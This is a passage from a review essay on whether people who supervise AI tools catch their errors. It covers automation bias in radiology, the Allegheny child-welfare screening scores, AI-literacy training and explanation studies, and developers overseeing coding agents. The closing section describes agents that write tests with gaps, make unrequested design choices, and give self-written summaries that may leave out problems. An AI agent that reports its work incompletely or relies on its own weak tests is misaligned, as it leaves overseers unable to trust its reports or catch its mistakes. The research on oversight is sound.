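This is one experiment with one kind of task, so the technique may still work elsewhere. Schlicker and colleagues point out that judging first could also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes more time. A single session can't test for that benefit.

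The experiment also differed from clinical practice. The physicians could not examine the patient or look at other test results, which would have given them more grounds for rejecting a bad suggestion. A real tool's accuracy is unlikely to fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A decline would probably be harder to notice if it were slower, or if the doctor were busy and at the end of a shift. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, though experience made no difference to the results.

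### Experience and wrong advice in radiology

Experience did make a difference in the mammography experiment that EDPS cites (Dratsch et al., 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The suggested rating was right for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the results by level of experience.

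| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the advice was wrong. But the figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they combine the benefit of one with the harm of the other. The suggestions also didn't come from a real AI. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher error rate than that of tools in clinical use, so the experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so at work.

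Researchers have since run similar tests with commercial tools. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the tool got wrong. For cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it.

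False alarms had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared (their specificity) rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. These images were evidently difficult, since most readers had wrongly flagged them without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious on their own, but only two marked with the tool. The tool had given it a low suspicion score, at most 35 out of 100, which may have reassured them.

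Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, also found that experienced readers coped well with false alarms. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, with and without a commercial AI tool. The tool marked a harmless feature on half of the scans. Without the tool, the three least experienced readers rated those places certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in only 7 and recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers rated the places certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings with or without the tool.

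The tool also helped the least experienced readers, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. There were three readers at each level, so one unusual reader could have changed any of these results.

An experienced radiologist can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the spot the tool marked, but a missed tumour has no mark, so the radiologist has to search the whole image as though the tool weren't there. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found cancers more accurately with AI support and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. That is efficient when the tool has marked the right place but risky when it hasn't. Many of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' experiment assumed that the makers had tuned the tool to find every aneurysm, and worried little about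 what it might miss. The tool missed no aneurysms in the experiment, so the experiment couldn't test whether this belief would have misled them.

People don't always catch an AI's false alarms more often than its misses. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of its misses and at least as large a share of its false alarms. They were still much more accurate overall with the tool, because it was right in 88% of cases.

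Results from real screening programmes are similarly encouraging. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. The radiologists with AI support also had 44% less reading to do. A tool can sometimes mislead its supervisors and still leave patients better off on average.

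### When radiologists are harder on the machine

Some radiologists treat an AI's opinion more critically than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women. Of these women, 85 had cancer, a far higher share than in a normal screening population. The first reader was either a radiologist or a commercial AI tool. The odds that the second reader would correct a first reader's mistake were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI.

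Distrust of machines explains only part of this. In half the cases, the second readers didn't know whether they were checking a person or the AI, since both left the same plain boxes on the image. Telling them raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. But some of the AI's mistakes were also easy to recognise. The second readers dismissed 63% of the large harmless calcium deposits it had marked, but only 21% of the harmless lumps. They had also read a one-page summary of the tool's common failures beforehand, which most users may never see.

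False alarms account for most of the difference. Across human and AI first readers, the second readers removed about half of the false alarms (193 of 394) but found only 20 of the 52 missed cancers. Despite the second readers' extra scrutiny, final decisions were right 80.8% of the time after an AI's first reading and 85.0% after a radiologist's, because the AI raised more false alarms to begin with. The study's listed affiliations include the company that makes the tool.

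### Call screeners and the faulty scores

The best evidence that supervisors can resist wrong outputs in real work comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. After the county introduced its screening tool in 2016, some scores were wrong because of a technical fault that made some database queries for a family's history return zero even though there were records to count. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the call screeners had seen. Most of the scores the screeners saw were correct or close, but some were far off.

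The screeners' decisions matched the recalculated scores better than the scores on their screens. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low and about 30% otherwise. When the displayed score was high enough that staff needed a manager's approval not to investigate, they investigated 66% of families. Among those whose recalculated score was below that threshold, they investigated 57%.

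The investigations suggest that the screeners were often right. They sent some families with displayed scores of 11 to 15 for investigation. More than half of those whose displayed scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others. The caseworkers who visited the families never saw the scores, so the scores could not have influenced them directly.

Someone who ignored the tool completely would also have made decisions that matched the correct scores better than the faulty ones. But the share of the highest-risk families whom the screeners sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71% after the tool's introduction, so they evidently gave the score some weight, along with other things.

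De-Arteaga and colleagues think three features of the job helped the screeners. They had heard the call, which the model didn't use. They could open the county's data system, where the family's records were correct even when the software had counted them as zero. And they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. By contrast, the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had little except the recording, and a radiologist looks at the same image as the AI.

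However, the screeners had limited ability to tell wrong scores from right ones. They overrode 43% of the high scores that should have been below the threshold, and 34% of all high scores. Treating these as a hit rate and an approximate false alarm rate gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of only about 0.25, or slightly more, since the 34% includes some of the wrong scores. This calculation tends to underrate the screeners, because they could have had good reasons for not investigating a family with a correct high score, such as a recent investigation. Still, their decisions differed less between right and wrong scores than the county might have hoped. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no comparable pattern for scores that were too high but below the highest range.

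The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. They are still only predictions, and a few had changed because officials learned more about the family after the call, for instance that a different adult was the suspected abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes mattered less than the fault. They could not run a controlled trial, because it would be unethical to give screeners false scores about children in possible danger. They also could not tell which of the three features mattered most. Screeners hired after 2016 may lack experience of working without a score.

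### Mistakes in fluent text

When a doctor uses a language model to draft a message, the draft can sound plausible but contain a false statement or leave out a warning. The doctor may find the error only by going back to the patient's records.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether primary care doctors caught errors in some AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 participants handled the errors inadequately. Together these figures suggest a sample of about 20 doctors, so the two-thirds is a rough estimate.

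Doctors may be more careful with AI drafts, or more reluctant to use them, when the patients are real. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live trials used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending them. They may still have missed errors, because a doctor can shorten a message or soften its tone without noticing that a fact is wrong.

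In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors finished discharge notes that an AI had drafted. One of the 50 drafts described procedures that never took place, including fitting a splint. Five of the six doctors removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. One case is too few to estimate how often doctors catch such errors, but five out of six is better than Biro and colleagues' average.

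Sánchez suggests that AI may help people more with some tasks than others because its output takes less effort to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that part of the image, while a doctor checking a written diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who could not, while the model alone scored 92%.

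This result also fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, but Goh and colleagues didn't measure why the doctors gained so little from the model. The doctors may have rejected good advice because they couldn't verify it, or they may have asked the model poor questions. As Sánchez says, the first explanation is still a hypothesis.

### Knowing about a bias and following it anyway

In all these studies, the supervisor had to discover the error. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, researchers told people what was wrong with the tool. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. A third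 worked alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many points an applicant had gained or lost for being a man or a woman. The participants still took the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether it was biased or fair, according to Gaudeul and colleagues in a conference summary.

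Even this modest influence changed who got chosen. People working alone tended to favour women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the biased AI it became a preference for men. The biased AI also made people favour Germans over Italians more strongly.

Participants ignored the AI's advice nearly half the time, so their behaviour wasn't simply automation bias. Gaudeul and colleagues describe it as algorithm aversion, and found that following either AI would have earned most participants more money than their own choices did. They report that participants overrode the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicants they preferred. But those preferences affected decisions about equally with and without an AI, so participants weren't necessarily using its advice as an excuse.

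Pay may explain part of the result, because the researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant performed and offered nothing for fairness. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had epistemic access to the bias but perhaps not the fitting intentions. A supervisor can know what is wrong with a tool and still not correct it if the organisation rewards something else.

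### Noticing that a tool has become unreliable

The Allegheny screeners made better decisions than they would have if they had followed the faulty scores, but there is no sign that they discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, because they could then have seen a zero where the records showed a long history. They also warn that screeners might have trusted such a summary and stopped opening the records. That could have made individual errors harder to catch.

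A screener can go against a wrong score without suspecting that the software is broken, because the score is only one consideration and a worrying phone call can outweigh it. A screener who investigates a family despite a low score may believe that the tool is working normally and that this family is an exception. If different people make hundreds of such decisions and nobody compares them, a fault can stay hidden.

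A sepsis warning system used in American hospitals shows how long poor performance can go unrecognised. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone independent evaluated it. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. Doctors and nurses must have known that many alerts were false, because they saw the patients. But the system gave no alert when it missed a case, so staff who diagnosed the patient themselves would have had little reason to think about the software.

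Radiologists could face the same difficulty after a software update. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced colleagues used to a good tool might overlook a change in its performance. This is an expert's judgement, not a finding, but it is consistent with the heart-sound experiment. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect such changes because they can look at many cases together.

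There is less evidence on this ability than on single errors. Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment is the only one here that measured it directly, and it may have made the task unusually hard because its procedure never told participants the correct diagnosis. The online workers in Bansal and colleagues' study got feedback after every decision, and they did learn where their AI failed. Physicians in practice get feedback on some decisions but not all. Repeating the heart-sound experiment with the correct diagnosis revealed for, say, one recording in five would show how much of the failure came from missing feedback and how much from the belief that the tool was 96% accurate.

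## Does teaching supervisors about AI help them catch errors?

If supervisors miss errors because they don't understand their tools, one remedy is to teach them about AI. Such teaching aims to build what researchers call *AI literacy*, the general knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and judge AI systems. A course might cover how machine learning works, why training data matters and what language models tend to get wrong. Because the course is general, a radiologist wouldn't learn from it how often the hospital's own tool misses a bleed.

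### West Point cadets and the public

The most encouraging evidence comes from the US Military Academy at West Point, where all students learn something about AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under.

Participants used the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

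The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both figures include rounds in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the public in 18.2%, based on the researchers' statistical model.

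The cadets knew more about AI, but they also differed from the public in other ways.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the experiment | 2025 | 2022 |
| Average AI knowledge score (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Women | 28% | 57% |

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped, although they say they can't prove it. Their analysis gives little reason to think that knowledge of AI made the difference. They scored each participant's AI background, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience, and people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The analysis looked only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a more complicated one. But cadets made fewer of these errors than members of the public with the same AI background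 score.

One possible reason is that the cadets were better at the task. There were only two answers to choose from, so the public's score of 52% in the practice rounds was barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's. In the analysis, practice scores didn't predict errors either, but five rounds are a crude test of skill, since someone guessing would get at least three right half the time.

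Cadets also changed their answers a little over half as often as the public, even when the adviser was human. That reluctance alone would protect them from some bad advice, even if they didn't understand AI. The three years between the experiments may matter too, since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but they accept that some of the cadets' familiarity with AI reflects those extra years.

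Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds against 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the researchers seem to have counted rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The percentages for cadets are shares of 516 rounds, and 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds would have had about 520 easy rounds with AI advice in total. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. Since cadets were usually right, such rounds could make up most of the 44.4%, so the figure doesn't measure how much they distrusted the AI.

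The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets were responding to information about reliability, which a person can use without knowing how an AI works.

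### A little knowledge and more reliance

The 702 members of the public came from a larger experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to about 9,000 adults. Their paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, reports that people who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed by it. Participants with middling AI background scores changed their answers after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the lowest scores and 16% for those with the highest.

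Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve by the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate their ability. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits, and experts know when to check. If so, a short introductory course could make a wary supervisor more reliant on AI, and only a much longer one would reduce that reliance. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned.

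Their curve also shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right, so a lower rate could mean that people resisted bad advice or ignored good advice. An additional analysis shows how many changes were improvements. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made on AI advice were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot.

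However, very few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, and because the questions were so hard, Horowitz and Kahn made them only a fifth of the background score. The rest measured familiarity and experience, such as having heard about AI in the news or used a translation app. The curve therefore reflects exposure to AI more than knowledge of it.

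The questions had little to do with supervising a tool. One was about which types of AI exist, and the right answer was "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning", three ways of training a model. A person could know all three terms without knowing that an aircraft-recognition system performs worse when a wing tip is hidden.

### Doctors who had taken the course

A tougher test is to give bad advice to people who have already been trained. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had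 deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. The 73.3% average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If this group did as well on those as the other group, they must have scored only about 62% on the three cases with errors. The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of each group used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

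Bad advice still influenced these doctors after twenty hours of teaching. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

All the doctors in a related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had also been trained in AI. Those who used the language model GPT-4o scored 71%, against 43% for those using conventional resources, according to LUMS, a university in Lahore. Goh and colleagues' doctors had gained almost nothing from a similar model, so training may have taught the Pakistani doctors to use it better. But the trials also differed in their doctors and cases, and neither compared trained doctors with untrained ones, so training may not explain the difference.

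In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly chose some final-year school pupils to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They followed 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. Reading the text did not significantly reduce that share, and pupils who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the trial.

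*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, published by the German research centre TRR 318, describes experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people sorted geometric shapes with an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Encouraging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. People need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but a general warning lowers their trust in both.

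Other teaching has worked better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop improved pupils' judgments of a language model's answers in a science task. The amount and kind of teaching may matter, since two hours allow more practice than a page of text, but the tasks also differed. None of these experiments with pupils or volunteers shows whether teaching helps supervisors months later at work, where they have a queue of cases and rarely see an error.

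### AI literacy and overconfidence

AI literacy may also be associated with overconfidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test and had to message ChatGPT at least once about each one. They got about 13 right, three more than a comparable group without AI, but thought they had got about 17 right. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

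The researchers found the same pattern in a second study, in which they offered 452 people money for judging their own performance accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy "might be very technical" and may not help people work well with AI.

That may be right, but Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with SNAIL, a questionnaire in which people rate their own abilities. Someone who rates themselves highly on "I can explain how AI applications make decisions" may just be confident, and so also tend to give themselves a high mark on a logic test. The finding is about people who believe they understand AI, who may not be the people who actually do. Overrating one's total score is also different from failing to notice a particular wrong answer.

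### Problems with measuring AI literacy

People's ratings of their own AI literacy are a poor substitute for a test. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between these ratings and objective measures. In the class that *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) describes, students who rated themselves higher tended to score lower on a test, though the class was too small to rule out chance. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, pupils' self-ratings did not predict how well they did the task. The workshop also changed these ratings very little, so a teacher who relied on them would have concluded that it hardly worked.

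A test with right and wrong answers can also fail if it covers the wrong things. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues taught a US Navy robotics course that included lessons for people who use AI systems but don't build them (*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, 2025). They began with an established literacy test and found some of its questions esoteric or out of date. One was based on the premise that humans were better than AI at proving mathematical theorems, and another on the premise that people understand irony and AI does not.

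Bogart and colleagues rewrote much of the literacy test, but it still didn't detect what the trainees had learned. The 13 trainees in the second group improved significantly on short quizzes about each lesson, but their literacy scores did not change significantly.

Questions about realistic situations predicted some practical skills better than the rewritten literacy test did. In one question, an AI predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, and someone compares its predictions with engineers' reports that contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue". The trainee has to recognise that the AI will have difficulty learning from such inconsistent reports. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.61 with how well people trained an image-recognition model for a robot, compared with 0.43 for the literacy test. The correlation was also higher for how well people could explain their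 reasoning about a practical task (0.70 against 0.24), but lower for how well they collected a set of images (0.39 against 0.51).

Only ten people had all the necessary scores, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Nobody took the scenario questions before the course, so we can't tell whether the course improved anyone's judgement. Still, an employer who wants to know whether staff can supervise a tool should probably test them on situations they will meet at work, because a certificate in general AI literacy may only show that they remember the terms.

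### Do explanations help?

A provider can have the tool explain each output as it appears, as an alternative to teaching supervisors about AI in general. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025) studied 410 human resources managers in Germany who looked at a recreated version of a commercial dashboard that ranks job applicants. The top-ranked applicant had an A grade but a much lower "skill match" than those further down, and nothing on the screen showed whether this was a mistake.

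All the managers first assessed the plain dashboard, then one of three versions with an explanation. The first explanation listed the features that mattered for the ranking, the second described what would have to change to alter the ranking, and the third summarised the model's general criteria. Each time, the managers answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual questions, such as whether the second-placed applicant had more suitable skills.

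Managers generally found the dashboards with explanations more useful and trustworthy, but their understanding mostly didn't improve. The table gives managers' average number of correct answers out of five before and after the explanation, grouped by how they had rated their own AI literacy.

| Explanation | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
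| What would change the ranking | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| General criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

The general criteria significantly reduced understanding at every level of literacy. Only the high-literacy managers who saw the important features improved significantly, and they started from a strangely low score of 1.98, when guessing would average 1.67. The other high-literacy groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck suspect that this group was unusual by chance, in which case part of its gain may just be a return to a more typical score.

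The managers who rated their AI literacy highest understood the plain dashboard least. Kalff and Simbeck see this as a possible sign of overconfidence. They used a shortened version of the questionnaire that Fernandes and colleagues used, so this finding is also about self-rated AI literacy. They tested whether managers could interpret the dashboard, not whether they would reject a bad ranking.

Research on other tasks suggests the same. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance. This may be because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. Language models' explanations can also be inconsistent, or unfaithful to how the model reached its answer (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible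 AI*, 2025). A supervisor who reads such an explanation carefully may understand the model less accurately than one who skips it.

Links to sources seem to be more useful than explanations. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. A reader can check whether a source supports the answer, but can do little with an explanation beyond judging whether it is convincing.

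### Which knowledge helps?

A supervisor with general AI literacy may know that tools make mistakes, but has to know where to look to catch one. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, and 25 of those errors are among the 100 scans from one old scanner. Without the tool, the supervisor would read 90% of any group of scans correctly.

| What the supervisor does | Errors left |
|---|---|
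| Accepts every output | 50 |
| Distrusts the tool and judges all 1,000 scans alone | 100 |
| Judges only the old scanner's 100 scans alone | 35 |

A supervisor who knows about the scanner prevents 15 errors by redoing a tenth of the work, while one who has learned only that AI is fallible, and acts on that everywhere, doubles the number of errors. Knowing about the scanner is *reliability knowledge*, which the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game learned by trial and error and the doctors at Duke Health learned from charts.

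Supervisors need to know how reliable their own tool is now, in the setting where they use it. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment had an accuracy figure for their tool, 96%, which probably made them slower to notice that it was failing. Scores from standard tests are even less useful. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* asks what 85% on MMLU, a well-known exam for language models, would mean to an everyday user, and proposes plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform. A summary for caseworkers would have to include how often the tool is wrong about families like those in their caseload.

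*Task knowledge* seems to help people use information about how good an AI is. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who had got every practice round right changed their answers to follow a well-tested AI about 20% of the time, compared with 16% for an AI still undergoing testing. Those who had done badly in practice treated both alike. People who can do the task have an alternative to the AI's answer, so they have a use for this information.

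Supervisors must also know how good they are at the task themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own competence made poorer decisions about when to rely on AI. Experts who misjudge how their ability compares with the tool's may reject correct advice if they are overconfident, or accept wrong advice if they are unsure of themselves.

Designers can build some task knowledge into the tool itself. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 800 online participants, who prepared for a humanitarian negotiation from 15 documents. Two versions of the software organised the AI's help around a framework that professional negotiators use, with headings for things like what each side can't concede. People who used these versions covered more of what a good preparation should include than people with an ordinary chatbot.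 But they didn't get better at identifying the risks of a proposed deal, and they rarely asked the AI to verify or challenge its analysis.

### Checking the output without understanding the tool

If supervisors catch errors mainly by knowing the task and how reliable the tool is, they may not need to know how the tool produced an output to check it. A doctor who sees that a patient never had a splint can delete the mention of one from a discharge note, and knowing how language models generate text wouldn't help with that correction. People routinely check their colleagues' work without knowing how their brains work.

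This argument is good where each output is visible and quick to check against something independent. It works less well for errors of omission, such as a missed tumour, which leave nothing to inspect. A radiologist who knows that the tool was never meant to find a certain kind of tumour can look for that kind themselves.

Supervisors can't check some outputs in time. Allegheny's call screeners have to decide long before anyone can know whether a two-year prediction was right, and pilots need to know what the autothrottle does during an aborted take-off before one happens. In such cases, people need *system knowledge*, especially knowledge of what the machine will do next and in which mode.

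A check can also fail because it relies on the same information as the tool. If reviewers had compared the Minab target with the military's own records, they would have found the same mistaken information there. A reviewer would have had to know where the software got its data to recognize that this check wasn't independent.

Checking outputs one at a time misses faults that show only across many cases. A manager might find each of a hiring tool's rankings defensible and never notice that the tool ranks women slightly lower on average.

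The supervisors in these examples need to know fairly little about their tools. The call screener should know what the score leaves out, and the pilot should know what the autothrottle does at low speed. A general course on AI is unlikely to cover either, but a provider could explain each in a single page about that tool.

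## Do people who supervise AI agents know what the agents are doing?

The tools described so far mostly give one output at a time, such as a risk score or a mark on a scan. An *AI agent* takes a goal, plans how to reach it and acts, for instance by running commands, editing files or using websites. Its supervisor has to judge a series of actions, many of which happen while the supervisor is doing something else.

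Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who use an agent let it decide how to do the task as well as carry it out. The agent can misread the goal, make a poor plan for a goal it has read correctly, or depart from a good plan. The supervisor follows its work through a plan, requests for permission, a log and a final report. The agent itself writes much of this material, whereas a radiologist using an AI tool can look at the scan, which exists independently of the tool.

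### One coding task from request to merged code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software development accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the models' public programming interface. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers.

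Suppose that a developer at an online shop asks an agent to let customers enter discount codes.

| Stage | What the developer can see | What the developer may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The instructions and limits they wrote | Whether the agent will follow all of them |
| Planning | A written plan | Decisions that the plan leaves open |
| Working | Permission requests and a log | Why the agent chose or changed an approach |
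| Testing | Which tests passed | Cases that no test covers |
| Reporting | A summary and a list of changed lines | Problems that the summary leaves out |
| Merging | The new feature working in the shop | Unusual orders that will make it fail |

Before the agent starts, the developer can set limits, such as a list of files it must never delete. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent a long time setting these limits, while others kept the default settings. One developer had asked another team to install the agent and thought that team had probably chosen the model, so this developer knew little about the agent they were supervising.

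The agent then proposes a plan that covers checking a discount code and reducing the price, but not what happens when a customer enters two codes. A human colleague would probably ask about that. One interviewee had learned not to leave such gaps, because an agent would make an important technical decision one way in one part of a project and another way hours later.

While working, the agent lets customers combine as many discounts as they like. It doesn't ask permission, because the developer has already allowed it to edit the shop's files. The log may record the choice, but most interviewees never set out to read the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the interviewees assigned small tasks that finished quickly. They tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long.

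The agent also writes the tests, and they have the same gap as the plan. Each test enters a single code, and all of them pass. Several interviewees took passing tests as evidence that the code was right, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code.

The developer's best chance to find the mistake is the *diff*, a list of every line added or removed. Version-control software produces it from the files, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account. But the developer has to read the right line and think about customers with two codes. One interviewee read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked. Others judged the work mainly by the plan. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had little task knowledge to check the code with, but said, "I reviewed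 every line and they looked legit."

If the developer finds the mistake and asks the agent to correct it, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review it again. If the developer misses the mistake, the code is merged into the shop's software and customers start combining discounts. To fix it, the developer then has to learn code they didn't write. One interviewee spent "quite a bit of time" changing a font size.

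These were heavy users at well-funded companies, and they described their own habits in the summer of 2025. People would see less of what agents do on longer tasks, especially when several agents work together. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who thought of such systems as teams with different roles. The developers described errors that spread from agent to agent, and agents that got stuck in unproductive loops. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour.

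A developer's knowledge of an agent also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic was writing about its Opus 4.6 model in February 2026 and promoting Opus 5 for long tasks by August. One person Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on a sense of what the agent usually gets wrong, but a new model may make different mistakes.

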